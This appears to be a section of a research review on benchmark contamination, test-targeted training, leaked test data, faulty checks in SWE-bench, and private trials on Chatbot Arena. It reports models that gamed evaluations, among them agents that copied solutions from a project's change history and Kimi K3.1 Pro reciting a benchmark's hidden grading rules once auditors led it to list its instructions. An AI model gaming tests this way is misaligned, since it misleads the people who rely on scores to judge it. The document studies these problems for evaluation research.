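| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models clearly led on all three tests, but only when the questions were multiple choice. Memorised answers are a poor explanation, because they should help in both formats. Practice with multiple-choice questions had probably raised all three scores. The multiple-choice results alone would have suggested that the newer models were better in general.

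Hugging Face chose the tests for the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard partly to avoid contamination, but newer models still led on all five that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried. Giving older and newer models the same preparation reduced the newer models' lead from 1.4 points to 0.2 on GPQA and from 1.5 to zero on MuSR. On MMLU-Pro the lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4, perhaps because that test has ten options per question and most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, preparation reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6.

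Zhang and colleagues extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning every model separately for each benchmark. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. After fine-tuning, a single component accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, which implies an effective dimensionality of about 1.3. The models' wide range of sizes helps explain the high agreement but not the increase, since the same models were compared before and after. Much of the earlier disagreement between benchmarks seems to have arisen because the models were not equally prepared for each one.

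### Matching the training text to ten benchmarks

Developers can also target benchmarks when they choose a model's pretraining data, the text it first learns from. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tested this by selecting text to match one of ten benchmarks at a time. Each selection gave the best or joint best result on its own target. Text selected for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, also improved results on MMLU, but text selected for Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, worsened MMLU results.

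*The Magic Correlations* (2026) similarly reports that data chosen to raise one score often lowers scores on other benchmarks in the same category. Among small models, Winogrande scores tended to fall as scores on other common-sense tests rose. A suite of benchmarks can reveal such trade-offs.

But when the researchers selected text for all ten benchmarks together, they avoided the trade-offs. Among the models they compared, the resulting model ranked between first and fourth on every benchmark. If a developer did this with a popular suite, the scores alone would not show how much of the improvement was specific to those tests.

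Some of the gain from targeting benchmarks might well be general. The researchers also selected text to match a different, varied group of benchmarks, then tested on the original ten. The average score was 60.9, compared with 59.6 when they matched the text to broad subject areas instead. Adding benchmarks to the targeted group raised scores on the untargeted ones after an initial plateau. Preparing for a varied enough suite can therefore teach skills that carry over, although a format common to both groups could explain part of the gain.

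### Narrow training data and a model's weights

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, looked for traces of narrow training in a model's weights. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters from scratch in four ways:

- on varied text throughout
- on the same text, but with larger training steps late in the run
- with a random tenth of the text repeated ten times in the first half of training
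- with the text of the first half rewritten in simpler, more common words, and its computer code converted to one language

The last two models returned to varied text for the second half of training. None of the four trained on material selected for a benchmark. The experiment used repetition and simplification to imitate the loss of variety that such training can cause.

Zou and colleagues calculated an exponent for each weight matrix in the model that measures how strongly a few patterns dominate it. Values between 2 and 6 are often a sign of good training. At the end of training, 78.6% of the matrices were in this range for the model trained on varied text, 61.2% with larger steps, 81.3% after repetition and 77.2% after simplification. They conclude that a model can recover from repetition, while an early loss of variety does more lasting damage.

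By this measure the lasting damage is very small. A model of this design has 224 such tables, so the difference between 78.6% and 77.2% is three tables. Changing the size of the training steps had a much larger effect. Differences in individual layers were clearer. Zou and colleagues report no benchmark scores for these four models, so the experiment does not show that either kind of narrow data raises targeted scores or lowers broader ones.

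Zou and colleagues compare targeted and broader tests using released models that process both images and text. AndesVL-4B scored 87.8 on questions about charts, ahead of Qwen3-VL-4B's 84.6, but only 27.1 on MathVision, a test of visual mathematics, where Qwen3-VL-4B scored 51.6. Both were built on the same model, and AndesVL's weights had changed less from the original. They suggest that such small changes go with narrower abilities. But a third model, InternVL3.5-4B, had changed about as little as AndesVL and scored 54.4 on MathVision. The three models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show what caused the uneven scores.

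### Whether preparation is legitimate

Preparing for a task is an ordinary way to learn it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare preparing models for a test to training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers did not ban the practice. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) makes a less favourable comparison, to coaching for IQ tests. Coaching raises people's scores on the part they practise but makes the test worse at predicting how they will do on other tasks.

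The right comparison depends on what the model has learned. Someone who wants help with arithmetic benefits from a model that has practised on 600,000 maths problems, even if another model could catch up with the same practice. Practice in choosing a letter from a list is much less useful outside tests. The small gap on MMLU's cloze version between newer models and older ones trained with as much compute suggests that the newer models had mainly become better at multiple choice and did not know much more.

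Comparing models after equal preparation is fairer for someone who plans to fine-tune one. A hospital that will train a model on its own records, for example, needs to know which model will be best after that training. Someone who will use a model as supplied needs its ordinary score, because any useful preparation is part of what they are getting. Zhang and colleagues also recommend testing models without extra preparation to learn how well they work as released.

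Researchers who claim that a new training method improves reasoning also need to prepare the models they compare equally for the test. Wang and Heckel (2026) showed this with the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. In published results, versions fine-tuned for reasoning led the original by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel briefly trained all the models further, first on one solved example and then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. In the second stage, they rewarded the answer that a model gave most often in 32 attempts. After this training, the average lead almost disappeared, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model, kept an advantage.

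Training on the test questions might itself have caused overfitting. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a mathematics benchmark called MATH500 and tested them on the other half, where the scores were almost as high. Their limit of 3,072 tokens per answer, roughly 2,000 words, is a more serious concern because it may have cut off models that reason at length. The published scores came from other set-ups, so the limit may partly explain why the 27-point lead shrank.

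Equal preparation also depends on the training material. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its MATH500 scores differed by more than 16 points. Their method avoids choosing a training set, but it can fail. Without the solved example, a model trained on clinical cases learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. Training also takes time. In one comparison, ordinary fine-tuning followed by testing took 32 times as long as testing alone, and their method took 6.6 times as long. Outsiders also usually cannot retrain a commercial model whose weights are secret.

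*Leaderboard Incentives* makes a theoretical case for equal preparation. It treats developers as competitors who each choose how to prepare for a benchmark, and proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, so whatever the developers choose, at least one could do better by changing only its own choice. If the organisers fine-tune every model before testing, there is exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

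### Small models and artificial doses

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and many used much smaller ones. A larger model may be able to learn patterns specific to one benchmark without losing other skills, so its scores on other tests might not fall.

Shibaev and colleagues fine-tuned models on one task alone, which isolates the effect of that training but is an unlikely way to build a general-purpose model. Companies can mix targeted examples with varied material, as the experiment with ten benchmarks did in a different way, so the losses in the coding table probably overstate the usual side effects. A more realistic experiment would train two copies of a leading model, only one of them prepared for a whole popular suite, and compare them on benchmarks published afterwards.

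## Audits of released models and of public and private benchmarks

Companies rarely disclose all of a model's training data, so researchers look for traces of the tests in the model's output. These audits can establish that a released model was trained on test material, but they are less good at measuring how much that raised its score.

### Recited test questions in four base models

The November 2026 audit *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* is the most directly relevant to averages over many datasets. It covers 20 public benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, and four base models with public weights: Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base.

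Researchers usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples followed by a question, and stop it once it has answered. The auditors let the models keep writing. A base model continues the text it is given, so after answering it will normally write another question in the same format. It has to make this question up unless it has seen the test, in which case it may write out a real one.

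The auditors counted a test example as leaked only if the model produced the whole question, all the options and the correct answer without having the example in its input. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no rewording. On programming exercises, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, so a different working program did not count.

ERNIE often met this standard. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, it wrote 15 more, and 14 of them completely matched questions in the test set. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, it reproduced the test set's misspelling "examble". The table shows the share of each test set that leaked.

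| Benchmark | DeepSeek | Hy3 | MiMo | ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A match does not always prove a leak. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of Winogrande, but that test consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can therefore infer the other.

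A low figure does not prove that a test is clean either, because a model may have learned an answer without reproducing it under these conditions. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval, with stricter checks. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it also reproduced the exact HumanEval+ reference solution for only 6.1%. HumanEval+ therefore looks nearly clean by the strict rule, although ERNIE had plainly memorized the questions.

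### How much of ERNIE's lead came from leaks

The auditors then recalculated every model's average over the 20 benchmarks, marking each leaked example wrong even if the model had answered it correctly.

| Model | Original average | Leaked examples marked wrong | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 85.17 | 68.55 | 16.62 |
| MiMo | 80.01 | 75.03 | 4.98 |
| Hy3 | 79.86 | 78.55 | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek | 77.95 | 76.48 | 1.47 |

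ERNIE fell from first place to last after the adjustment for leaked questions. The adjustment overstates how much the leaks helped, because ERNIE might have solved many of the leaked questions without having seen them. Its OpenBookQA score, for instance, dropped from 98.6 to 14.2, but DeepSeek scored 95.8 on the same test with no detected leaks. The questions are therefore easy for models of this kind, and ERNIE would presumably have got most of them right anyway.

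The published scores allow a less severe estimate. ERNIE leaked at least 5% of the test examples on eight benchmarks, excluding Winogrande. DeepSeek and Hy3 leaked little, so they provide a comparison.

| Group of benchmarks | ERNIE | Average of DeepSeek and Hy3 | ERNIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight where ERNIE leaked most | 86.9 | 76.8 | 10.1 |
| Other 12 | 84.0 | 80.3 | 3.7 |

If ERNIE's real lead was 3.7 points on both groups, the leaks added about 6.4 points to its average on the eight benchmarks, or 2.5 points to its average over all 20. Without the leaks, ERNIE would have scored about 82.6 and still come first.

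This estimate could easily be too generous to ERNIE, which may have learned some of the other 12 tests without reciting them. Benchmark-targeted training could also have raised its scores on those tests. But the estimate could also be too harsh, since half of the eight benchmarks are programming tests and ERNIE may be better at programming than the other two models. The leaks inflated the average, but the audit does not establish which of the four models is best. Testing them on new questions written in the same way as those in the eight benchmarks would give a much better answer.

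Averaging over 20 datasets gave limited protection because the leaks affected so many of them. ERNIE had substantial leaks on eight benchmarks, not all of them independent. HumanEval and HumanEval+ share their questions, as do two other programming tests, MBPP and MBPP+, so two leaked sets of questions could inflate four of the 20 scores.

### Hidden rules that Kimi K3.1 Pro knew

The same audit examined Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives an AI agent practical tasks on a computer and checks the results with a program that the agent does not see while it works. One task asks for a four-voice harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The checks limit how high and low each voice may go, but the instructions do not give these ranges. When the auditors got Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from Moonshot AI, to list its instructions, it included all four ranges.

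To look for such hidden rules, the auditors let the model attempt each task normally and, separately, wrote the start of its reasoning in a way that led it to list its instructions. An AI judge then compared any rules in the model's output with the hidden checks. The table shows how many tasks had at least one match.

| Setting | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Its predecessor, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal attempt | 9 of 63 tasks | 1 of 63 |
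| Listing its instructions | 34 of 66 | 6 of 66 |

A match can result from a good guess. Anyone who has studied harmony knows roughly how high a soprano sings, and a capable model may similarly infer what a sensible check would require. Kimi K3 partly controls for such guesses, but a newer model may also be better at guessing.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* cites stronger evidence from a report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker. They edited a task so that its instructions contradicted a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule. A model that was only guessing what the task required should have followed the new instructions. In their runs, Kimi K3.1 stated hidden rules as if they were its instructions in 23.3% of attempts, and Kimi K3 never did.

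These results suggest that information about the checks got into the model's training. They do not show how it got there or how many tasks the model would have failed without it. Any resulting gain would be sample overfitting, so testing the model on a different agent benchmark should reveal it.

### Faulty checks and leaked solutions in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. That February, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, citing one problem that raises scores and another that lowers them.

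The first was faulty checks, which make capable models fail. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the checks required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. Another description covered one bug in a mathematics program, but the checks also tested whether two others had been fixed.

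About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, are faulty. If passing them requires inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, not far above the best score at the time. Faulty checks may therefore explain much of the slowdown. The engineers reviewed only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the share of faulty problems among the other 362 may be quite different.

The second reason was contamination, which lets models pass tasks they might otherwise fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these, a Django task, required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this setting around version 4.1.

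To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the benchmark for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solutions, so a second AI judge checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only the ID number of one task, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of both the repair and the description.

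OpenAI did not estimate how far contamination had raised the scores. Leaked knowledge could have added at most 6.2 points through the 31 nearly impossible tasks, but it may also have helped with ordinary ones. Faulty checks make contamination matter more as scores rise, because further gains must come increasingly from the problems with those checks, where having seen the original solution is a particular advantage.

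### The replacement lasted five months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

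Even by the lower count, only 72.6% of the tasks were sound, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some broken ones. Some checks were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. Models may also have guessed or known the unstated requirements. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had replaced this benchmark with DeepSWE in its coding index in June because some models copied the solution from the project's change history instead of solving the task.

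That index combines several tests, and replacing SWE-bench Pro changed the order at the top. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. A score so far below the others, which the average alone would have hidden, is a reason to examine the test as well as the system.

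Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that companies kept advertising scores they had reason to doubt. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, it noted beside the SWE-bench Pro score that AI companies had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote about several versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task after either audit, because those verdicts would have let others recalculate scores using only the sound tasks.

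In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced all six tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard. Leading models had nearly reached human scores on some of them, there were signs of contamination, and some questions contained errors. Hugging Face closed the leaderboard in March 2025, when its maintainers thought the new tests were becoming obsolete and might encourage developers to improve their models in irrelevant ways. Using six tests did not make the leaderboard last, because all six had been public and popular for the same period.

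### Private trials on Chatbot Arena

Memorised answers are of little use on Chatbot Arena, because its questions come from the public and change every day. A visitor types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on two million of these contests and found that companies can still fit their models to such a test. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena.

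Some companies could test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories.

To test how much a developer could gain by entering several versions of a model and keeping the best score, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 20 points, so chance alone could easily produce a 17-point gap. With 27 equally good versions and the same margin, the best score would typically be about 20 points too high. Votes collected after the release would gradually reduce this excess. Meta's versions were presumably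 not equally good, so choosing the best would also have selected some real improvement.

Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Cohere had considered both good enough to release, and they did well on different benchmarks. Arena visitors may really prefer the higher-scoring version, so the gain from choosing it would last on the Arena but might not carry over to other uses.

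Private trials also give companies training data. A company that runs its models on its own servers receives the requests that Arena visitors send to them, so testing more versions brings in more requests. Cohere's share of the requests rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with public weights together received less than a third.

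They then fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount of training the same. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. This is distribution overfitting, and new questions do not prevent it if they resemble the old ones.

The experiment shows what a company could gain from such data, but not what any company did with it. Singh and colleagues propose that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

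### Do benchmarks with hidden questions last longer?

Keeping test questions private is the obvious response to contamination. To see whether this helps, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks for language models in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They asked which benchmarks had become saturated, meaning that the leading models are close to the highest score anyone has reached and can no longer be reliably told apart.

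They measured this with an index based on the scores of the five best models. Let s₁ be the best score, s₅ the fifth best and SE the standard error of the difference between them. Then

saturation index = exp( −((s₁ − s₅) / SE)² )

The index is 1 if the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. On MATH-500, the best model scored 99.2% and the fifth 98.2%. The researchers put the standard error at 3.4 points, so the index is exp(−(1.0/3.4)²), or about 0.92. (This standard error is deliberately large. To keep the biggest benchmarks from dominating, the researchers treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n.)

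Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

Benchmarks with hidden test data were about as saturated as public ones, but only four of the 60 had hidden data. If hiding the data halved the rate of saturation, we would expect one of those four to be saturated instead of two, and chance could easily produce or conceal a difference that small. The finding is therefore only weak evidence that hiding test data doesn't reduce saturation.

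Akhtar and colleagues report that benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, but the difference remained at comparable ages. Experts may write questions that are harder to answer by superficial tricks, or they may just write harder questions, which take longer to saturate even if developers tune their models to them just as much. One of the study's examples of a benchmark that resisted saturation over time is ARC-AGI, but leading models have since come close to a perfect score on its first two versions.

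### Saturation is not overfitting

A benchmark may saturate because the models have mastered the task. If five models can all do school arithmetic, they will all score near 100% on new arithmetic questions too, and none of them has overfitted. Faulty checks can also cause saturation by keeping the scores of all the leading models just below the same ceiling, as seems to have happened on SWE-bench Verified.

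Overfitting can even make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose the five best models all score 80% on a test of 400 questions, giving a saturation index of 1. If one company then trains its model on leaked answers and the model's score rises to 95%, the index falls to about 0.11. The benchmark appears to distinguish between models again, although the new gap is entirely due to the leak. The speed at which benchmarks saturate is therefore weak evidence about whether secrecy prevents overfitting.

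Akhtar and colleagues call for studies that compare different patterns of exposure. Such a study could begin with 3,000 new questions, divided at random into three equal parts:

- a public part, with questions, answers and scores all available
- a hidden part, on which developers can get scores but never see the questions
- a sealed part, on which nobody runs a model until the study ends

After two years, the organisers would run old and new models on the public, hidden and sealed parts, which the random division makes equally hard apart from chance. If the new models' scores had risen more on the public part than on the sealed part, the difference would measure the combined benefit of access to the questions and repeated scoring. A larger rise on the hidden part than on the sealed part would show the benefit of repeated scoring alone. The hidden and final test sets in Kaggle contests already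 allow the second comparison, but only over a few months and without a public part.

If each part had 1,000 questions, the gap between two parts would be uncertain by about 3.5 points for a model that scores 80%. To detect small effects, the organisers would need to test many models and repeat the study on other subjects. Like any fresh test set, the sealed part would also miss most distribution overfitting.

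### What hiding and renewing questions can prevent

Some organisers regularly add new questions, and *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions LiveBench and LiveCodeBench as examples. LiveCodeBench also records when each problem appeared, so researchers can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training. A sharp drop on the later problems suggests that the model had memorised earlier ones, provided the later ones are no harder.

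Hiding and renewing questions work against different ways of raising a score.

| How the score rises | Effect of hiding the questions | Effect of renewing the questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model has memorised answers | Stops this unless the questions leak | Stops this for questions newer than the training data |
| Developers keep the luckiest version | Does not stop this | Removes the luck at each renewal |
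| The model has practised on similar questions | Makes this harder if the format is also secret | Does not stop this if the recipe stays the same |

The strongest reason to hide tests is to guard against memorised answers, which audits have found in several released models. ERNIE, for example, could not have reproduced OpenBookQA from memory if its questions had never been public. If hidden questions leak, organisers can limit the damage by replacing them.

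Neither method does much to prevent gains from training on similar questions. Chatbot Arena gets new questions every day, yet models trained on its data still improved far more on similar requests than elsewhere. If a suite renews the questions in ten datasets but keeps their formats, developers can still train models on similar questions for all ten.

### The costs of secrecy and renewal

Outsiders cannot check a hidden test, so they have to trust whoever keeps it. The organisers of Chatbot Arena gave some companies opportunities that others apparently did not know about. A company that writes its own test has a more obvious conflict of interest. Ganhotra gives the example of OpenAI's internal programming benchmark, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and its predecessor 68.5%. OpenAI published no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks or how it had checked them, so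 outsiders cannot judge how good the benchmark is.

Ganhotra proposes an audit trail for every leaderboard. It would include how people reviewed the tasks, which unstated requirements the checks assume, what the organisers did to prevent leaks, and a second score on any part of the test known to be cleaner. Organisers could publish most of this for a hidden test without revealing its questions, especially if an independent reviewer had access to them.

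Hidden questions can also leak each time a new commercial model is tested on them. Agreements not to keep the data, like those ARC Prize requires, help only if the companies honour them. Organisers could avoid this risk by running the model on their own computers, but a company with secret weights would have to be willing to hand them over. Even without a leak, hundreds of teams using the same hidden test can overfit to it through adaptive reuse, as they adjust their models in response to their scores.

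Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is an earlier version of the benchmark on which Kimi K3.1 Pro recalled hidden rules. Its organisers reviewed its 89 tasks and tried to cheat on them before release, but Buchanan and colleagues still found faults in 28. Outsiders had already reported about half of these, which they could not have done if the tasks had been secret. After the repairs, some agents scored over ten points higher and some moved by up to three places, though the overall ranking stayed much the same.

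About four in ten of the faulty tasks had broken after release because software packages or websites they depended on had changed. A test can therefore become invalid even if its tasks stay the same, so organisers have to maintain old tasks as well as write new ones.

Renewal also makes scores harder to compare over time. If one model answers the March questions and another the September questions, a difference in their scores may come from the questions rather than the models. The organisers can run the older model again, but its maker may have withdrawn it. Small batches of new questions make each score less precise. Larger batches are expensive to write, and questions written in a hurry are more likely to be faulty.

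Organisers can recover some of the benefits of openness by publishing questions after they retire them. Outsiders can then look for errors, rerun old models and check whether the organisers treated everyone alike. But retired questions are ideal practice material for the next batch, so the organisers would occasionally have to change the format and sources as well as the questions.
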